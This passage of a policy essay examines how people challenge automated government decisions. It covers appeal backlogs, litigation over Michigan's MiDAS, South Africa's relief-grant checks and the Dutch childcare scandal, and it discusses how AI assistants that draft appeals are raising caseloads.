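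The researchers read the department's algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that Canada requires for such systems, and a peer review by the National Research Council. The program does well in both documents. It uses a decision tree, a model that reaches its result through a series of simple questions. The peer reviewers praised its transparency but suggested trying more complex models. The department kept the tree because it was easier to explain. The assessment rated the system's overall impact as moderate and its impact on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". But only nine of its 65 risk questions required a long answer, and according to the assessment, many of the supporting documents, such as those on bias testing, were not public.

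The researchers also collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit communities on Canadian immigration. They used software to group the posts by topic, then read the three groups specifically about visitor visas, which made up about 5% of the total. These applicants tried to work out how much money was enough, whether a US visa would speed things up, and how long they would have to wait, but didn't discuss decision trees. One person said Canada had refused a friend a transit visa because his assets were insufficient. The friend had reported having C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours, and the poster asked whether that was "not enough".

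Das and colleagues describe three gaps between the official account and the applicants' experience. Applicants can't follow the program's logic, although auditors can. Applicants believe their nationality and where they apply affect their treatment, but the documents hardly discuss either. The assessment also gives little weight to waiting, although a late visa can make someone miss a wedding. One woman wanted her parents with her when she gave birth in November, and was afraid that a second refusal would harm their chances of getting a visa later.

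Reddit users aren't typical of all applicants, and about 160 posts can't show how common these problems are. The study also can't show that the program caused a refusal. When an officer decides that an applicant doesn't have enough money, the applicant can't learn from a published decision tree how much would have been enough. Much of what frustrated these users could also have happened in an office that processed applications only on paper.

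An applicant whom the program doesn't select for quick approval goes through the slower process and may wait months longer than someone it does select. The system issues no refusal at that point, so she has nothing to appeal. She may not even know that a program has sorted her application.

### Deciding to object and proving it

A vague explanation also discourages people from objecting. Ana stands to gain €2,400 over a year. Suppose an appeal would cost her €300 in unpaid leave and advice. If she knows only that her income was "too high", she may put her chances at one in ten, which makes the appeal worth €240 to her, less than it would cost. If she learns that the program used March alone, she might put the chances of the same case at nine in ten, which makes the appeal worth €2,160.

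Knowing how similar cases ended would help too. Robodebt's victims had no easy way to find out. Canadian applicants share their experiences on Reddit, but this helps people with common problems more than those with unusual ones, and the advice may be wrong.

Ana then has to prove that she is right. She needs several months of payslips and perhaps a letter from her employer, who has already been slow to pay her, confirming that the €600 was overdue. An online form may have one box for monthly income and nowhere to explain that March was unusual. The agency could make this much easier by contacting the employer directly or by checking her income for February.

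The person who decides Ana's appeal needs information and authority as much as an official who approves decisions in advance does. An official who sees only "income €2,200, limit €1,800" will probably confirm the refusal. One who sees the underlying payments but can't depart from the one-month rule might sympathise with her and still have to turn her down.

Agencies and companies don't always argue in good faith either. Diakopoulos cites research on dozens of disputes over AI systems, which found operators denying responsibility, playing down the harm, blaming their own staff, withholding information and restricting the ways people could complain.

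### A queue that grows faster than it moves

Suppose Ana's agency makes 20,000 decisions a week and people appeal against 5% of them. It can decide 400 appeals a week.

new appeals each week = 20,000 × 5% = 1,000

growth of the backlog = 1,000 − 400 = 600 cases a week

If the agency hears appeals in the order they arrive, someone who appeals *t* weeks after the system starts will find 600*t* cases ahead of her. At 400 a week:

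wait in weeks = 600*t* ÷ 400 = 1.5*t*

Each week the system runs adds a week and a half to the wait. If Ana appeals in the tenth week, she waits about 15 weeks. Someone who appeals after a year has 31,200 cases ahead of her and waits 78 weeks, during which she gets no housing benefit. The rule in *Goldberg v. Kelly* protects people already receiving payments, so it would not help her.

Hiring enough staff to decide 1,000 appeals a week would stop the backlog from growing but wouldn't reduce it. To clear a year's backlog in the following year, the agency would have to decide 1,600 a week, four times its original capacity. The agency could instead spend less time on each case. If ten officials have 350 hours a week between them, they can give each of 400 appeals about 52 minutes. With 1,000 appeals, they would have 21 minutes for each, and more of the rulings would probably be wrong.

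Correcting the program is usually better. If 60% of the appeals come from people the one-month rule misjudged, using three months' income instead might cut new appeals from 1,000 to about 400, which the existing staff could handle. The agency could also decide one such case carefully and apply the result to all the similar cases in the queue.

The model uses a fixed appeal rate of 5%, but some people will give up when they hear that the wait is more than a year. The backlog will then grow more slowly, and an agency that judges itself by the number of appeals may think that its decisions have improved. The rate could also rise if AI makes appeals easier to write. With 20,000 decisions a week, the agency can keep up only if people appeal against no more than 2% of them.

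### Why reversals don't measure errors

The largest body of data on appeals against fast decisions comes from social media and other online platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires these platforms to give users reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account. Larger platforms must also offer a free internal complaints process, and may not decide complaints using automated systems alone. Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, but its ruling doesn't bind the platform.

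Platforms report billions of moderation decisions a year to a public EU database. By the European Commission's count in February 2026, users had challenged about 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaints processes since 2024. Platforms had reversed nearly 50 million of them, or about 30%.

A 30% reversal rate on appeal doesn't mean that platforms get 30% of their decisions wrong, because people who appeal are not a random sample. Many users know that they broke the rules and don't appeal, which raises the reversal rate relative to the error rate. Others have a good case but don't notice the decision or don't think that appealing will help, which lowers it.

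An agency's overall error rate cannot be calculated from its reversal rate alone. Suppose Ana's agency eventually hears all 1,000 appeals from one week's 20,000 decisions, rules correctly on each, and reverses 300 decisions, a reversal rate of 30%. The error rate across all 20,000 decisions could be anywhere from 1.5%, if none of the 19,000 unappealed decisions was wrong, to 96.5%, if all of them were, though neither extreme is likely.

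Appeals also miss a whole class of mistakes, because people whom an agency pays by mistake rarely complain.

To estimate the error rate, the agency has to check decisions that nobody appealed. If it reviewed 400 of the week's decisions at random and found 40 wrong, it could be fairly confident that the true rate was between 7% and 13%. That would take about as much work as reviewing one week's appeals.

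The share of appeals that succeed is an imperfect measure of how many of the appealed decisions were wrong. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears disputes with platforms, reported in September 2025 that it had overturned the platform's decision in over three quarters of more than 1,500 cases. Some of these reversals were default decisions for the user, made because the platform hadn't supplied the content in question, so they don't show that the original decision was wrong.

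The platform figures show that an appeals process can handle huge numbers of complaints, but they are weaker evidence of what a government could do. A platform can restore a post at almost no cost, whereas an agency that reverses a refusal has to find the money. Platform users can complain with a few clicks, usually without providing documents such as payslips. They can often post somewhere else, while Ana can't apply to a competing housing agency. A platform mostly enforces rules that it wrote for its own service. A government agency applies public law to people who never agreed to its terms, so it owes them stronger reasons and a ruling from someone independent.

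### A remedy for one person

If Ana wins her appeal, the agency corrects its record of her income, starts paying her and sends the money she missed. If she lost her flat in the meantime, she may have to bring a separate claim for compensation and prove that the refusal caused the loss.

A regulator can act on a broader problem, but that may take years. In 2020 a French human rights group complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The drivers objected, among other things, to being automatically shut out of Uber's platform. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands. It fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU.

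The Dutch regulator ruled on the automated decisions only in August 2026, fining Uber nearly €825 million, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). It found that no human had been involved when Uber deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that Uber will appeal and says its policies include human review. A driver who lost his income in 2020 has therefore waited six years for a decision that may be overturned, and the fine doesn't by itself compensate him.

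An agency may also concede one person's case to keep its program. Diakopoulos lists strategic concessions among the ways operators resist a challenge. The Australian government tried something similar during Robodebt when it recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to avoid a ruling on income averaging.

Ana's agency could do the same without any bad intent. The official who handles her appeal corrects the March figure and moves on to the next of several thousand appeals. The agency could probably search its records in an afternoon for everyone else it refused after one unusually good month, but Article 22 does not require it to.

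## Changing the system through courts, auditors and elections

If Ana's agency won't look for the other people it refused after one unusually good month, someone has to force it to. The official who hears her appeal usually can't, because the one-month rule may be set by a regulation or by a supplier's settings that he has no power to change. A judge who agrees with her may still rule only on her own case, and the program will then keep using one month's income to assess other applicants.

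Suppose a court case to change the rule costs €60,000. Ana stands to gain €2,400, so she won't bring the case alone, but 500 people in her position could share the cost at €120 each. To find one another, they need records that the agency holds. An independent auditor may have to check enough files to show that the mistakes have a common cause. The court has to accept that the group has standing, the right to bring that particular case, and it needs the power to suspend or repeal the rule as well as criticise it.

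Countries differ a good deal on who has standing to sue. US federal courts generally require a plaintiff to show that the defendant has injured her or soon will, which is hard for someone who doesn't know that a program scored her. Dutch courts more readily allow organisations to sue. In 2018 a coalition of civil society groups sued over SyRI, a system that combined data from many public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, and the government stopped using the system.

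### Objecting before the rule exists

The one-month rule is easiest to remove before it takes effect. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make, change or repeal a binding rule must normally publish a proposal, invite public comments and give reasons for the final version. The agency doesn't have to follow the comments, but a court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. Repeals also need reasons, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that regulators had not properly justified dropping a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. If a welfare charity explained during the comment period how the one-month rule affects people who are paid late, it could spare an agency thousands of appeals.

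Public consultation only works if officials read the comments. The Citizen's *ConCourt strikes down Public Procurement Act over flawed public participation process* (2026) reports that South Africa's Constitutional Court struck down the entire Act on 17 September 2026 because parliament had not consulted properly. Legislators had received more than 2,000 comments but considered only 20% of them, blaming a lack of time. The Act was not yet in operation, so the court could void it without disrupting any contracts.

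Ten weeks later the same court rejected two challenges to the consultation on a national health insurance law, one of them by six votes to five. According to The Rio Times' *Court Lets South Africa’s Health Law Stand* (2026), 11,564 people had attended hearings across the country, and the judges held that the public needs enough information to take part but not every detail of the costs. The dissenters objected that one chamber had spent about eight minutes on the bill. Neither law concerned AI, but legislatures have a strong reason to read public comments when a court can strike down a whole Act because they went unread.

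The US government has been trying to write and remove rules much faster. In July 2025 the Washington Post described a presentation by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, about an AI tool that would review some 200,000 federal rules and mark about half of them for removal by January 2026. According to the presentation, the tool had made decisions on 1,083 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks. Housing staff told the newspaper that the tool had misread some of them, and the White House said it had not approved any single plan.

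In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation wanted to draft regulations with Gemini, Google's AI model. The department's general counsel told staff that a draft should take the model no more than 20 minutes and that the rules only had to be "good enough". He wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. The department had already used AI on one aviation rule, still unpublished at the time of the report.

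These are mostly aims. The White House counted 646 deregulatory actions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. That number can't be compared directly with the target of 100,000 rules, because one action can remove many sections and many of the actions may not have involved AI, but it is no evidence that the government came close.

The administration has also reduced the checks that follow a draft. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to repeal regulations they considered unlawful without inviting comments, wherever an exception in the 1946 Act allowed it. In October the White House office that reviews regulations cut its usual 90-day limit for reviews to 28 days for deregulatory actions and 14 days for repeals of plainly unlawful rules. Both changes apply whether or not an agency uses AI, but they increase the risk from a tool that misreads statutes. If the tool wrongly marks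 a rule as unlawful and officials agree, the repeal can skip public comment and get a shorter review, so fewer outsiders will see it.

Faster drafting can weaken public comment even if the comment period stays the same length. For example, if a charity has two lawyers and each needs a week to answer a proposal, they can answer about 17 in 60 days. If agencies propose 100 changes that affect its clients in that time, the charity will be unable to answer about 83 of them.

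The United Arab Emirates went further in April 2025, when its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office. AI is meant to link federal and local laws with court rulings and public services, track the effects of legislation and suggest amendments, much as O'Reilly proposed for regulation. The government expected this to make law-making up to 70% faster, but that forecast was mainly about research and drafting, and there seems to be no published independent evaluation of it. The country also has fewer outside checks that could slow law-making. The rulers of the emirates appoint half the members of its Federal National Council, which can recommend changes to a bill but can't block it, and residents can't vote out the people who adopt the AI's suggestions.

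### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Once a faulty system is running, a lawsuit can force an agency to look at files that nobody appealed. Michigan introduced MiDAS, a program for administering unemployment benefits, in October 2013. It compared what claimants and employers had reported and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. The program created some of these discrepancies itself, because it could spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt spread them over a year.

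The program sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account she had stopped checking when she found work. If she didn't answer within about ten days, it could issue a finding of fraud against her without any official reviewing the case. She then owed the benefit plus a penalty of four times the amount, so an alleged overpayment of $1,000 became a debt of $5,000 before interest. Many people first heard of the accusation when the state took their tax refund, after the appeal deadline had passed.

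In April 2015 claimants and a trade union sued in federal court. The state ended fully automated fraud findings that August and agreed to review past cases in a settlement in early 2017. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No* repeats the best-known statistic about MiDAS, that 93% of its flags were wrong. That figure comes from the agency's first review, which covered 22,427 automated findings. After completing its review, the agency put the error rate at 85% for some 40,000 fully automated findings and 44% for roughly 22,600 involving staff, or about 44,000 false accusations in total. The error rate was roughly half as high when staff were involved, but still far too high, and the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

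The agency refunded about $21 million, and in 2017 the legislature reduced the penalties. Compensation took much longer. Claimants brought a separate class action in September 2015, and the state argued that they had sued too late. In 2019 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that the deadline ran from the day the state took someone's money, not from the day it sent the notice. In 2022 the court ruled 4–3 that the claimants could claim damages under the state constitution, and the state settled for $20 million that October.

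The wrong findings stopped after 22 months. Robodebt, measured from its pilot, took about two and a half times as long to stop. But people who had lost wages and homes waited seven years after the lawsuit was filed to learn that there would be compensation. The $20 million settlement would have been about $450 each if divided among 44,000 people. The class was smaller, so its members got more, but everyone outside it got nothing from the settlement.

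### South Africa's relief grant

In South Africa, claimants won a sweeping court order over the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant, and the state appealed. The government introduced the grant in May 2020 for people of working age with almost no income. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23. Since April 2022 people have had to apply online, and a program checks them against government databases and gets from their bank the amount they received that month. Anyone who received more than R624 is refused.

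Suppose a woman's sister sends her R700 for a funeral. The bank check counts the money as income, so she loses that month's grant. She can appeal online, but the regulations don't allow evidence that she didn't provide when she applied, so she can't submit a letter explaining the R700.

Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when the new regulations came in. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes the drop to the digital process, but the same regulations also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, which must account for some of it. The charity Black Sash challenged the lower limit in June 2022. The government settled and had raised the limit to R624 by August, but it kept the online form and the automated checks.

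The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign #PayTheGrants challenged the checks themselves in July 2023. They sued in the public interest as well as for themselves, so they did not need to name every person refused, and they gathered affidavits from 79 applicants. On 23 January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, found for them on nearly every point. Both sides had accepted that the databases were out of date, and he thought it absurd to expect poor applicants to correct the government's records. He accepted that the state must guard against fraud but concluded that it was using these checks to exclude eligible people and save money.

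Twala ruled that the database and bank checks, the online-only rule and the ban on new evidence were invalid. He held that only regular income counts, so the funeral money would not. Between 10% and 15% of successful applicants were not being paid each month. He gave the state four months to produce a plan to fix this and a second plan to raise the grant and the income limit. The state had asked for about two years.

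The government has not yet had to do any of this, because an appeal in South Africa normally suspends the court's order. *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2025) reported in March 2025 that Twala had given the government permission to appeal. The suspension protects the state from the court's decision during the appeal, whereas Germany's suspensive effect protects a citizen from the state's decision while she disputes it.

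The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, describes judges asking why people too poor to buy a phone couldn't get help at a government office. The state's lawyer replied that there were about 15 million people on the system and that human processing would bring "administrative paralysis". He has a point about the monthly checks, since 15 million checks at five minutes each would require nearly 9,000 full-time officials. But Twala's order doesn't obviously require officials to do those checks. If 200,000 people a month disputed a refusal and each file took half an hour, the state would need around 700 officials.

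*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the claimants told the court a third of the database checks wrongly excluded someone and 99% of appeals failed. These are the claimants' own figures, and the failure rate means little when people can't submit new evidence on appeal.

The state's better argument is that judges shouldn't decide how to spend so much money. The Treasury says the changes could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year, roughly three to four times what it had budgeted for the grant in 2024/25. The claimants' lawyer answered that these were the highest possible costs and that his clients wanted gradual increases. Much of the cost comes from raising the grant and the income limit, and courts usually leave such priorities to elected politicians. Letting a woman explain a deposit is a different sort of claim, and the state conceded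 in the High Court that its appeals process was too narrow. By asking for everything in one case, the claimants may have tied an easy correction to a very contentious one.

*Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had still not ruled on 25 November 2026. The government is also holding back its plan for a permanent basic income until the court rules, and has extended the present grant to March 2028. More than three years after the case began, the claimants have a judgment in their favour, but the rules they challenged still apply.

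### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch courts were part of the problem for years. The state pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks their claims later. From the mid-2000s the tax authority applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis. A mother who had received €10,000 but could not document €500 of her own contribution might have to repay the full amount. Officials labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan.

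From 2013 a self-learning program helped choose which applications officials would check, and it scored applicants without Dutch nationality as a higher risk. Amnesty International later found that the officials who received these high-risk files were not told why the program had picked each one. The data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory. Officials, not the program, set the debts, using a harsh reading of the law that the country's highest administrative court upheld in parents' appeals until October 2019.

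In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families whose allowance the tax authority had stopped over suspected fraud at one childminding agency. The Ombudsman recommended compensation but could not order anybody to provide it. That same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that it had acted wrongly and should pay the parents, but her superiors disregarded her advice.

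Two journalists, and two members of parliament who kept demanding documents, turned this into a national scandal. One of the politicians, Pieter Omtzigt, belonged to a governing party. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered unprecedented injustice, and it blamed ministers, civil servants, judges and parliament itself. The government promised €30,000 to each victim. It estimated at the time that about 26,000 parents were affected, and it has since recognised more than 40,000.

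### What the election punished

Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the scandal on 15 January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. The election was an unusually good test of whether voters punish a government, because the wrongdoing was recent and undisputed and the government had admitted responsibility.

Rutte's party gained a seat, and the four coalition parties together went from 76 of the 150 seats to 78. In January 2022 they formed another cabinet, again with Rutte as prime minister. The Socialist Party fell from 14 seats to nine, although its member Renske Leijten had done as much as anyone in parliament to expose the scandal.

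Voters were also weighing the pandemic, housing, the climate and other issues. The victims were too few to win a seat by voting as a bloc. About 10.4 million people voted, so a seat took roughly 70,000 votes, and 26,000 couples had only 52,000. Voters who were furious about the scandal could also have found a reason to avoid nearly every large party, since most parties had supported the crackdown on benefit fraud and Labour had been in government during some of the worst years.

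Voters did reward Omtzigt himself. His party lost four seats, but more than 340,000 people voted for him by name. He left to found a new party, which won 20 seats in November 2023. In December 2024, seven years after her memo, Palmen became the minister responsible for compensating the parents. Few whistleblowers can have been vindicated so completely. The new party lost every seat in the next election, in October 2025.

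Elections did have some effect. Three politicians lost their positions before anyone voted: the finance minister's deputy in charge of the tax authority, who resigned in 2019; the economy minister, who left at once in January 2021; and Labour's leader, a former social affairs minister, who withdrew from the campaign. Ministers who face voters in eight weeks have good reason to resign over something that a government with no voters could ignore, though the cabinet might also have fallen to a vote of no confidence. An election also allows a new majority to repeal the rule for everybody, which no ombudsman can do, but voters can't reliably use an election to tell that majority to do so.

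### Who can invoke the rules on AI

Governments have recently adopted many rules specifically for AI, which could shorten these fights if the people affected could use them. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) examined whether they can. The title uses two Sanskrit words from the economist Amartya Sen, *niti* for rules and institutions and *nyaya* for the justice that actually reaches people. For each rule, they asked who is affected, what harm anyone tracks, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct it.

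The researchers focused on North Carolina, where they interviewed nine members of the state's AI council and read 31 documents, along with 18 from other states. An AI model helped sort the texts, and the researchers checked its work and judged the legal force of each provision themselves. They found that duties that help the state keep track of its own systems, such as keeping inventories, had taken effect first. North Carolina also requires agencies to notify people whom their AI may affect, but the policy says it creates no enforceable right, so a benefits claimant who gets no notice has no remedy under that policy. Procedures for challenging and correcting an AI-assisted decision were still recommendations, with dates from late 2026 onwards.

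North Carolina gives people much stronger remedies for AI harms by private individuals than for those by state agencies. A person who appears in an AI-generated intimate image can sue whoever is responsible and have the image destroyed. A person wrongly refused by a state agency that used AI in its decision has no equivalent AI-specific claim. Gaikwad and colleagues worry that inventories and published plans might win the public's trust before any binding protection exists. They call this a risk to test and haven't shown that it has happened.

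A duty that nobody outside the government can enforce may still do some good, since superiors and auditors can insist on it, but it is easier to remove. A 2024 US federal memorandum required agencies to tell people about certain uses of AI and let them opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 dropped both requirements, while the duty to keep an inventory of their AI uses, which dates from 2020, survived. Laws last longer but don't always let the affected person enforce them. Colorado's new AI law, which takes effect in January 2027, entitles consumers to notice, correction and human review, but only the attorney general can enforce it, so a person with a good case has to wait if that office has other priorities.

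Claimants in North Carolina still have their ordinary right to appeal to the county, the state and then a court. But they have no reason to mention the program in an appeal, because they have no enforceable right to be told that one was used. The study is also limited to one state in September 2026 and includes no interviews with residents.

### Speed, reach and remedy

| Route | Speed | Whom it reached | What it achieved |
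|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge to consultation (South African procurement law) | Before the law took effect | Everyone the law would have covered | The whole Act void; parliament may start again |
| Group lawsuits (MiDAS) | Four months to the end of automated findings; seven years to a damages settlement | The agency's review covered people who had not sued; the damages did not | Refunds and $20 million |
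| Public-interest case (SRD grant) | 18 months to judgment; no final ruling after 40 months | Potentially every applicant | Checks declared invalid, but the order is on hold |
| Ombudsman and parliamentary inquiry (Dutch childcare benefits) | 41 months from the Ombudsman's report to the cabinet's resignation | Parents nationwide | Resignations and €30,000 for each victim |
| Election (the Netherlands, 2021) | Two months after the resignation | The whole government | The same coalition returned |

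The times aren't directly comparable, since a lawsuit is timed from its filing, while the Dutch authority had been ruining families for more than a decade before the Ombudsman reported. Five examples are also too few to show which route is generally fastest. Still, the bodies with the widest powers were slow, and the Ombudsman, which moved early, had no power to compel anyone. The routes worked better in combination. In Michigan, the lawsuit led to the review, which found thousands of people who had never appealed. In the Netherlands, the documents that politicians and journalists obtained succeeded after 15 years of individual appeals had failed.

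A power to suspend a program while the slower bodies do their work would help most, and courts often have that power. A South African judge can put an order into effect during an appeal, but only in exceptional circumstances, and the claimants must prove both that waiting would cause them irreparable harm and that acting at once would cause the state no such harm. People who can't buy food should not find it hard to prove the first. The second is much harder to prove, because the state will probably never recover a grant paid to someone who turns out not to qualify.

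## Using AI to challenge automated decisions

A court order can help thousands of people who never appealed, but they may wait years for it. AI could help much sooner by giving each claimant some of the help a lawyer would. Ana, whose housing benefit claim failed because of one month of unusually high earnings, could show a chatbot the refusal letter and her payslips and have an appeal ready that evening. If everyone else the agency refused did the same, its officials would have far more appeals to read.

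### What Ana's assistant could do

Schmitz and colleagues list the tasks that an AI agent could take over for someone dealing with a government. The table applies their list to Ana and adds the task of searching for other people with the same complaint.

| Step | What the AI would do for Ana | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Notice the refusal and the appeal deadline | Mostly a proposal |
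| Finding the error | Compare the letter with her payslips and the rules | People ask chatbots about their rights, with unknown accuracy |
| Gathering records | Fetch payslips and bank statements and attach them | Some tools help people prepare documents; automatic fetching is mostly a proposal |
| Drafting | Write the appeal | Common |
| Filing and follow-up | Complete the online form and chase the agency | People mostly do this themselves |
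| Finding others | Look for people refused for the same reason | A proposal |

Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 potential surges, and in 87% of them language models helped people write legally sophisticated text. The researchers saw no sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. But officials often notice AI by how a letter reads, so they could easily miss an agent that fills in a short online form.

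How well an assistant can find an error depends on the program it is checking. With Ana's payslips and the income limit, it could work out that the agency had used only her March pay. It could not tell from her file whether a predictive model was biased against people like her, because checking that would require many people's results.

There is little evidence that using AI changes the outcome of these challenges. *An AI chatbot can explain your rights* (Malik, 2026) describes a September 2026 study by the UK organisation JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, which found that one in six people who had been in a legal dispute had used a chatbot. The researchers examined 77 conversations but could not establish whether they had helped to resolve the disputes. In Australia, a pilot of Hear Me Out, which helps people find the right complaints body and prepare documents, assisted more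 than 400 complaints. Nigeria's Podus AI, which drafts petitions and complaints, has more than 33,000 users. These figures do not show how many people got what they asked for.

For benefits, the closest evidence comes from Germany's social courts, where claimants now challenge costly refusals more often. Schmitz and colleagues report no evidence that claimants' chances of success have increased. There seem to be no comparable figures for insurance or planning appeals. An agency could produce such figures by offering an AI assistant to a random half of the people it refuses and comparing how much each half eventually receives. Comparing people who chose to use a chatbot with people who didn't would be misleading, because the groups probably differ in education and in the strength of their cases.

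### Danaher's algorithmic partners

Danaher considered this remedy years before chatbots were common. If citizens can't understand the programs that govern them, each could have a personal program to help, which he compares to a private AI assistant. The attraction is that people would no longer have to rely on experts to tell them what an algorithm had done. (He also discusses building such programs into the human body, which he calls much more speculative.) He doubts the idea would work, for three reasons.

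Data mining benefits whoever controls large datasets, which means governments and companies. Ana's assistant has one file, while the agency has 20,000 new decisions a week. To check a complex model, claimants would have to pool their results or get a legal right to the agency's records.

Few people could build an assistant themselves. They would depend on those who can, and Danaher thinks this leads back to rule by experts.

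Danaher's last objection draws on chess. At the time, teams of people and computers played better than either alone, but strong players did not make the best teammates because they tended to second-guess the computer too much. If the same holds for dealing with governments, citizens would do best by following their AI assistants' advice without understanding it. Danaher fears that such partnerships could hasten the loss of human participation they were supposed to prevent.

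How much this matters depends on what Ana wants from her assistant. If she wants the €2,400, following its advice is no more unusual than following a lawyer's. If legitimacy requires that she understand the decision, winning an appeal she can't follow doesn't make the decision legitimate, though in her case the assistant could explain the mistake in a sentence.

Deferring to AI is also risky when its advice is bad. Justice Adam Hatcher, president of Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, gave a chatbot a partly invented story about being dismissed. In less than ten minutes, it suggested that he could realistically expect $15,000 to $40,000, Dynamic Business reports. A tenant in New Zealand who used AI to claim $40,000 over problems including unsafe drinking water and a broken dryer won $80, according to The Next Web's *Australia's workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims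 have helped drive a 70% workload*.

### Whose side the assistant is on

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) address a concern close to Danaher's worry about dependence. They expect the first successful AI agents to be "platform agents" by default, which large technology companies control and design to serve their own interests. They propose "agent advocates" instead, which would act only for the user and run on her own device or in an encrypted private cloud. An advocate could also do some of the work of coordinating with other users, which now takes so much effort that people rarely do it.

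Kapoor and colleagues think this requires public access to computing power and to capable AI models that platforms don't own, open standards that let agents work together safely, and market rules that stop platforms from shutting agents out. They also want credentials that identify an agent and whoever is responsible for it. Ana still couldn't build her own assistant, but she could choose among several and switch if she stopped trusting one. Kapoor and colleagues concede that nobody has worked out how to make an agent reliably loyal, and that a company that serves users at first may later stop.

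Their proposal concerns online platforms, and part of the argument doesn't carry over to governments. An advocate can weaken a shopping platform by helping people buy elsewhere, but Ana has only one housing agency. A conflict of interest specific to government can also arise if the company that sells the agency its decision software also supplies Ana's assistant, since the company would then have a reason not to make appeals too easy.

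Firms that take a share of what they win for clients have the opposite incentive. Schmitz and colleagues note that claims companies have long submitted template claims in bulk, and that AI makes this cheaper. The Netherlands responded to a surge of objections to property tax valuations by stopping such firms from collecting fees on certain requests.

### When everyone appeals

When an appeal cost Ana €300 and could win her €2,400, it was worthwhile only if her chance of winning was above 12.5%. If an AI assistant cuts the cost to €30, the threshold falls to 1.25%. More people will then appeal, including some with good cases who didn't know it and some with almost no chance of winning.

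In the earlier queue, an appeal rate of 5% made the backlog grow by 600 cases a week. If the rate rises to 15% and the agency can still decide only 400 appeals a week:

new appeals each week = 20,000 × 15% = 3,000

growth of the backlog = 3,000 − 400 = 2,600 cases a week

The wait now grows by six and a half weeks for each week the system runs. If Ana appeals in the tenth week, she waits about 65 weeks instead of 15. If appeals were longer and each took twice as long to decide, the staff would decide only 200 a week and the backlog would grow by 2,800 a week.

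No large agency's appeals are known to have tripled because of AI, but smaller increases are well documented. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that language models have "drastically increased" the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. The Fair Work Commission, among the best-documented examples, used to receive a little over 30,000 cases a year. It received 40,190 in 2023–24, 44,075 in 2024–25, and 44,039 in the first ten months of 2025–26, a pace of about 53,000 a year. Hatcher expected the workload to have risen by more than 70% in three years. If the appeal rate in Ana's agency rose by the same proportion, to 8.5%, the backlog would grow by 1,300 cases a week.

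Hatcher says AI is the only reasonable explanation for most of the increase. According to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*, the first clue was how many applications contained AI-generated language. Recent labour reforms had also given the commission new powers, but HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?* reports Hatcher as saying that the growth was in traditional kinds of claim, such as unfair dismissal. This makes the reforms a less likely cause, but other causes, such as a worse job market, are still possible.

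Tomlinson and Meers (2026) caution in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?* that it isn't yet clear whether, where or how much AI is responsible for rising caseloads. They also ask whether AI would increase caseloads by telling people that they have a claim, or only by making the paperwork easier for people who already knew. In the first case, some of the new demand would come from people who should have been able to bring a claim all along.

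The Fair Work Commission has slowed down as its caseload has grown. It aims to issue 90% of reserved decisions (those given some time after the hearing) within 12 weeks, but had managed only 85% when Gadens' *The impact of generative AI on the Fair Work Commission* appeared. AI is not the only possible reason. The commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) also mentions budget constraints, resourcing problems and more people representing themselves.

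Complaints are getting longer too. Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, quotes the head of an association of British council lawyers as saying that complaints once ran to about two pages and most are now around ten times as long. Schmitz and colleagues found letters of more than 4,000 pages in some German social court cases.

Some British judges have had a better experience. Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026) reports that the Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, told peers that many judges found AI-assisted submissions from people without lawyers shorter and easier to digest. Both accounts may be accurate. People in court have to set out a case even if they can't write clearly, so AI may make their submissions more orderly. Councils used to receive short complaints about problems such as missed bin collections, and AI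 now makes these longer by adding case law.

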